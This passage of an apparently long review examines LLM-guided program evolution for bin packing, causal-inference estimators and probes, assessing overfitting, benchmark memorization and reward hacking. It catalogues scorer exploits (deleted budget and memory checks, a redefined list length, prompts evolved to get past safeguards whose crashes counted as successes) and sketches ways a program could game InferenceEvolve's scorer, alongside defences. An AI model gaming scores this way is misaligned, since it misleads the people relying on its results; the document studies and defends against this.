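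Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, explain why the evolved rules win where they do. The OR rule gives an empty bin the same score as a bin that would be left with more than 21 units free, and an empty bin is always available. It therefore never picks a bin that would be left with 8 to 21 units free, and about half of its code has no effect. The rule reduces to putting the item where it leaves 7 or fewer units free, and otherwise using the first bin that keeps more than 21 units free.

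The evolved rule works partly because items have a minimum size of 20, which makes smaller gaps useless. The rule also needs many items still to come, because a bin with plenty of room will then probably get a better match later. With fewer than 90 items, best fit beats the evolved rule on average.

The Weibull rule follows the same principle, but its formula is so opaque that Herrmann and Pallez had to discover this by experiment. The most important number, a free space of about 20 units, doesn't appear in the code. They rewrote the principle as a rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for ample room. Once they tuned the thresholds for each distribution, which takes minutes on a laptop, this simple rule outperformed the evolved rules even on the distributions those rules had evolved on. On Weibull items, it beat FunSearch's rule by 0.12% and best fit by 3.39%. Herrmann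 and Pallez seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same problems they report results for, so a margin as small as 0.12% could be partly luck.

The two-threshold rule also works on other distributions, as long as there are many items and few small ones, but it needs retuning for each one. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the model contributed optimization rather than insight. They also concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. An evolved program can thus be a useful clue even when its exact form works only on the data it was evolved on.

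### What InferenceEvolve's held-out replicates can detect

Wang and colleagues excluded the held-out replicates from the search, which guards well against fitting the noise in single replicates. Searching on half of the replicates instead of a fifth did not produce clearly better programs, as it should have if that kind of overfitting were severe.

Wang and colleagues also used the held-out results to pick the best of the 12 runs. They describe the 14.41 on ACIC 2022 as the result of the final run with the best RMSE, so they selected the run and measured its performance with the same held-out results. To show how much this selection alone could change the result, the table compares the reported best with the best of 12 random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the runs. The spread is calculated from the published standard errors, assuming they are over 12 runs.

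| Benchmark and measure | Mean run | Standard deviation between runs | Expected best of 12 draws | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, √PEHE | 1.39 | 0.07 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| ACIC 2016, √PEHE | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LaLonde, √PEHE | 0.704 | 0.055 | 0.61 | 0.598 |
| ACIC 2022, RMSE | 22.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 14.4 |

The best reported results are about what one would expect from taking the best of 12 runs. They may not be due to luck alone, since the runs used different models and settings, and some surely produced better programs than others. But the best figures would have been even better with 50 runs of the same method.

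Checking how much of the lead is real would not require a new search. Each search used only half of the available datasets. If the two random seeds drew independent halves, about a quarter of the datasets (around 75 for ACIC 2022) are unused. Running the 12 final programs on those would give an unbiased score for the winner. Google's ERA avoided the problem in its batch integration task by choosing among its runs with one set of cells and reporting results on others.

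The standard errors in the table also leave out the uncertainty that comes from which replicates the team happened to hold out. They measure only how much results vary from one search to the next. On IHDP the choice of replicates could matter a lot. The standard error of 0.38 for GPT-4o's program over 50 replicates implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 between replicates. An average over 20 replicates would then have a standard error of about 0.6, far more than the 0.02 that Wang and colleagues report for the evolved programs. Comparisons between two programs on the same replicates are more reliable, because both are tested on the same hard ones.

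The held-out replicates also come from the same simulator as the search data, and IHDP is the extreme case. Every replicate contains the same 747 infants with the same characteristics and treatments, and only the outcomes change. The best IHDP program weights each infant based on how unusual its characteristics are, so the weights are the same in every replicate. If those weights happen to suit these particular infants, they will also help on the held-out replicates, and nobody could tell that apart from a real improvement.

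ACIC 2016 has more variety, with five simulated processes. But 20 replicates drawn at random from all five will include every process about 96% of the time, so the held-out replicates almost never contain a process new to the search. The original competition had 77 settings, so most remain available for a harder test.

### What the simulators reward

Curth and van der Schaar criticized the field's reliance on IHDP in 2021, in the paper that also explains how Hill built the dataset. They argued that semi-synthetic benchmarks may not resemble real data and can systematically favor some estimators, and that papers rarely acknowledge this.

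On IHDP, for example, the effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve, so it is at least as complicated as either outcome. DR- and R-learners are most useful when the effect is much simpler than the outcomes, as with a drug that helps everyone equally. IHDP lacks that simplicity, so it favors estimators that model the two outcomes separately.

InferenceEvolve's results on IHDP fit this pattern, since 21 of the 24 final programs were X- or T-learners, which begin with separate outcome models. The seed was also an X-learner, so the benchmark isn't the only possible reason. An analyst whose treatment has a nearly constant effect shouldn't choose an estimator based on the IHDP result.

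The language models may also have memorized the simulators, because the formulas for IHDP were published in 2011 and the code and data for all four benchmarks are public. The ACIC 2022 prompt is the only one that doesn't name its benchmark, but it lists the columns by name, and a model trained on the public files might recognize them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out memorization. They reply that no replicate appears in both the search and the final test, so a model gains nothing by repeating a single memorized dataset, and that they judge gains against the seed program on held-out replicates. These precautions address the less worrying form of memorization. A model that remembers the IHDP formulas could write a program that fits an exponential curve to the untreated infants and a straight line to the treated ones. That program would do very well on every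 replicate, including the held-out ones, and would beat the seed by a wide margin.

There is some evidence against the use of the formulas. Without any search, GPT-5 wrote the worst of the six working programs on IHDP, which would be surprising if it were using them. The parts that Wang and colleagues describe in their best evolved IHDP program are general-purpose, and none is an exponential curve. Weaker forms of memory are harder to rule out. A model may recall from many papers which estimators do well on IHDP and try those first.

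Wang and colleagues largely agree with the critics about the gap between simulation and practice. They write that strong results on semi-synthetic data don't guarantee similar results in real observational studies. They present the system as a way to search for estimators "within established benchmark regimes", not as a replacement for expert analysis, and point out that users can easily plug in new benchmarks. This is a fair description of what they tested, but it is a much more modest claim than the abstract's conclusion that evolution can optimize causal inference programs "even when outcomes are only partially observed".

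### Tests on unseen simulators and real trials

The easiest stronger test would be to run the final programs for IHDP, ACIC 2016 and LaLonde on each other's benchmarks, next to BART and the causal forest. The programs have the same kinds of input and output, so they could be run this way after renaming the columns and adjusting how the programs read them. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The gains would be general if the evolved programs kept their lead, and specific to the simulator if they fell behind, as the Weibull packing rule did.

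A search could also hold out whole processes instead of single replicates. With ACIC 2016, it could use four of the five processes and test on the fifth, then repeat this with each of the others held out. This resembles how an analyst would use an evolved estimator, since real data come from a process that was not used in the search.

Sim and colleagues took a more aggressive approach, using an evolutionary search to create problems on which a chosen packing rule beat all the others. They tried this for ten rules and found 100 such problems each for nine of them. When they mapped the problems by their features, those won by evolved rules and those won by handmade rules mostly fell in different regions. Researchers could similarly search for simulated processes on which an evolved estimator loses to its seed. The results would show where not to use the estimator, which an average over benchmarks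 can't show.

The cleanest way to avoid memorization is to use a simulator written after the model's training cutoff. Gideoni and colleagues considered cutoff dates when choosing their tests. GPT-4.1 nano, which answered the AIME questions, had training data up to June 2024, before the 2025 competition. An easier check would be to repeat the IHDP search with the benchmark's name removed from the prompt and the columns relabeled. A clear drop in performance would mean that the name had helped.

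None of these tests involves a real treatment effect. Testing on one requires observational data on a question that a randomized trial has already answered, as in LaLonde's study of job training. InferenceEvolve's LaLonde benchmark replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, so the original comparison remains available as a test. The evolved program could estimate the effect on people who took the training, using the survey group as the comparison, and the result could be checked against the trial's estimate of $1,794. The raw difference between the groups is far from that figure, so a program that works only when there is little confounding would fail badly.

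This test also has weaknesses. The trial's estimate of $1,794 is famous enough that a language model may know it, so the program would have to be final before anyone ran it on the real data. That estimate also has a margin of error, and a poor estimator can match a single study's result by chance. If the better of two estimators came closer to the trial's result in 60% of studies, detecting this with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 190 independent trials, each paired with an observational study.

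Such pairs are expensive to collect, so it would make sense to use simulators to discard weak programs and save the few available trials for the final candidates. The trials would have to stay out of the search entirely, because each round of scoring against them would make them a less reliable test.

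## Programs that exploit the scorer

An overfitted program does the intended task, but does it well only on data like the data used in the search. When Sim and colleagues tried FunSearch's Weibull rule on other kinds of items, it still put every item in a bin but wasted a lot of space. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task. If a scorer counted only the bins, a packing program could improve its score by leaving out half of the items.

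Testing on new data usually exposes overfitting but often misses reward hacking. In bin packing, for example, a program that leaves out half of the items uses few bins on any sequence, so the scorer itself needs to be fixed.

An exploit can begin as an ordinary bug. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for shrinking a language model's cache, the stored results that save the model from reprocessing the whole prompt for every new word. Each rule decides which parts of the prompt to keep within a budget. One edit dropped the few characters of code that enforced the budget, so the program kept the entire cache, lost no information, and got an artificially high score.

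### How an exploit spreads

A bug that inflates a program's score can spread further in an evolutionary search than in handwritten software, because the search chooses high-scoring programs as parents for new ones. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

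An exploit could spread quickly under Vesper's settings. Each island holds at most five programs, and 70% of the time the search picks a parent from the top fifth, which is one program. An exploit with an impossible score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of its island's new programs, and migration would then copy it to neighboring islands. In a MAP-Elites grid, no legitimate program could score high enough to replace it in its cell. Many systems also show the language model their best programs as examples, so the exploit would appear in prompts too.

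### Documented exploits

Cheng and colleagues found exploits in four of their ten computer systems problems:

| Task | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Placing AI models on graphics processors | deleted the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on |
| Copying data between clouds | left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
| Balancing the parts of a large language model across processors | gave zero weight to 97% of the parts |
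| Improving a team of AI agents | bypassed one stage of the evaluation |

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant described a program that created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python lets the author of a new type decide what the standard length function returns, so a scorer that uses that function to count the points in a construction could give credit for points that don't exist.

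In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind encountered both overfitting and reward hacking while searching for better probes. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One AlphaEvolve run tested about 2,500 probe designs. A probe's accuracy depends on its random starting values, and the search favored designs that got lucky ones, so the designs improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested. The team reduced this overfitting by training each design several times from different starting values.

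Late in the run, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was a prompt that asked for a crazy idea nobody else would think of. The code was strange but did not exploit the scorer. The last design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.87% for a simpler design from early in the run and 3.53% for an ordinary probe of the kind the search started from.

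The exploit the team observed came from a separate search for prompts that could get past the safeguards. Some evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure reduced the problem.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to check a program's output before scoring it. After the cache exploit, Poudel and colleagues required each rule to return exactly as many distinct, valid positions as the budget allows. They reject any other output instead of giving it a low score. The check is looser for rules that keep the prompt in whole chunks, because rounding to chunks changes the count. As they describe it, that version doesn't compare the count with the budget, so a similar exploit might still be possible. Cheng and colleagues likewise required every part of the language model to get at least one copy.

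Such checks are reliable and easy to run, but people often think of them only after an exploit has appeared.

Another defence is to limit which code the model may change. Cheng and colleagues report that rewriting whole files made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot than making small edits within a marked block. With small edits, the memory limit in the first row of their table could have stayed outside the block, where no program could delete it. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They support this with examples but don't count exploits under each method. Limiting edits is not enough by itself. AlphaEvolve can't change the scorer, but the list with a false length could still make the scorer give a wrong score, because it has to handle whatever the program returns.

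Held-out data help if they are scored with a different metric. If the same flawed scorer grades both the search data and the held-out data, an exploit scores well on both. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend tracking metrics that the search doesn't optimize. They typically begin with a small run, find out why the other metrics lag behind the score, and fix the scorer before starting a larger run. The mathematicians also did short trial runs before the long ones.

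They also had help from a critic, a language model that reviews the setup before a run. Its prompt lists loopholes that AlphaEvolve's developers had already encountered. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the critic found common loopholes effectively, but exploits remained common during the runs. The study doesn't compare runs with and without the critic, and it acknowledges that evidence for such tools is limited.

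The only defence with a controlled test is a second model that reads each candidate program and rejects exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues tested it in Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square. Every setup had the same budget of 40 million tokens and two runs. Each row of the table combines two setups, one in which the agents could look up past attempts in a database and one in which they couldn't:

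| Model writing the programs | Programs rejected by the screen | Highest raw score without the screen | Best valid score with the screen | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.8% and 16.6% | over 10 billion | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.62721 | 2.63598 |

The scores over 10 billion are clearly exploits. The circles can't overlap, so their total area is at most 1 and their 26 radii can't add up to more than $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models produce more exploits and need more screening. The experiment supports this only weakly, since it covers one task and two models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini also did the screening and might have overlooked its own exploits. However, its unscreened runs produced no impossible scores, so the finding of zero exploits for that model is plausible.

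The benefit of screening is less clear. The best valid score with GPT-5.2-Codex was the same with and without the screen, although the unscreened runs contained exploits. The searches may have found the good packings before the exploits, since Vesper needed only about a tenth of the budget to match AlphaEvolve's result. The screen also used tokens, so the searches with GPT-5.2-Codex produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected programs were legitimate. On this task, a rule that rejects any score above 2.88 would have caught the blatant exploits without a second model. A second model is more useful where nobody knows the highest possible score, as with most estimators.

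### How exposed InferenceEvolve is

Wang and colleagues use some of these defences:

| Defence | In InferenceEvolve |
|---|---|
| Checks on outputs | penalty scores for crashes, infinite or missing values, and lists of the wrong length |
| Limits on the code that may change | the prompt allows changes only within a marked block, but the model must write full rewrites |
| Held-out data | replicates that the search never uses, graded on the true errors |
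| Critic before the run | none reported |
| Second model that screens candidates | none reported |

They also run each program in a separate process with a time limit and remove the true effects from its data.

Full rewrites are probably less dangerous here than they were for Cheng and colleagues, whose memory limit disappeared because it was in the file that the model rewrote. An InferenceEvolve program only returns numbers, and the scorer computes the errors itself. A rewrite can drop steps of the estimator, but with true scores this would normally make the error larger.

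The most damaging exploit would be to read the true effects from the benchmark files. Running programs in a separate process doesn't prevent this by itself, and pandas, one of the four allowed libraries, can open data files. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they block access to files. But it's very unlikely that a final program did this, because a program with the true effects would have an error of zero, and the lowest √PEHE they report for IHDP was 1.03, from a proxy-guided run.

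A program could also recognize a replicate from its first few outcomes and return a memorized list of effects. On IHDP, the five search replicates contain 5 × 747 = 3,735 individual effects. At three or more tokens per number, the full list wouldn't fit within the model's limit of 8,192 tokens per reply. Testing on the held-out replicates would also expose such a program.

A program that relied on a single stored number would be harder to detect. Hill's simulation sets the average effect on the treated infants to exactly 4 in every IHDP replicate. A program could recognize the dataset by its 747 rows and 25 characteristics, then shift its estimates so that they average 4 among the treated, which would work equally well on the held-out replicates. A program that uses memorized outcome formulas is a milder problem because it still estimates the effects from the data. The steps that Wang and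 colleagues describe in their best IHDP program do not include a stored average of 4.

They do not report checking any of the programs for stored answers or other exploits. Language models and graduate students reviewed the final programs to classify their methods, not to look for exploits.

A simple test is to add 3 to the outcome of every treated infant and run the program again. This raises every true effect by 3, so a program that estimates effects from the data should return estimates about 3 higher. The estimates of a program that always returns an average of 4 for the treated would still average 4.

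The proxy scores leave more room for exploits, although the ACIC 2022 proxy does penalize overly wide intervals. On the other three benchmarks, the proxy compares each person's estimate with a noisy pseudo-outcome. A DR-learner computes similar pseudo-outcomes and then fits a model to them, which removes most of the noise. If an edit removed the model-fitting step, the program would return the noisy pseudo-outcomes and match the scorer's targets almost perfectly.

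Suppose a quarter of the people get the treatment and everyone gains 3. Outcomes are 10 or 6 with treatment and 7 or 3 without it, each equally often. With perfect nuisance models and a large sample, the proxy scores are:

| Program | Proxy score | True √PEHE |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the true effect of 3 for everyone | 0.72 | 0 |
| Returns the pseudo-outcomes | 0.93 | 4.6 |

Only the R-loss penalizes the second program, and its weight is just 0.2. Both programs get the average effect right, so the ATE term doesn't separate them. With real data, the true error would be unavailable to reveal the problem, but someone reading the code would see that the last step was missing.

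There is no evidence that any of the proxy runs found this exploit. The most relevant runs to check would be the failed ones on ACIC 2016, because their estimates of individual effects worsened much more than their estimates of average effects. The exploit would produce that pattern, but other causes could too. The final programs are public, and the 48 from the proxy runs total about 6,000 lines, judging by the median lengths that Wang and colleagues report, so a person could read them all.
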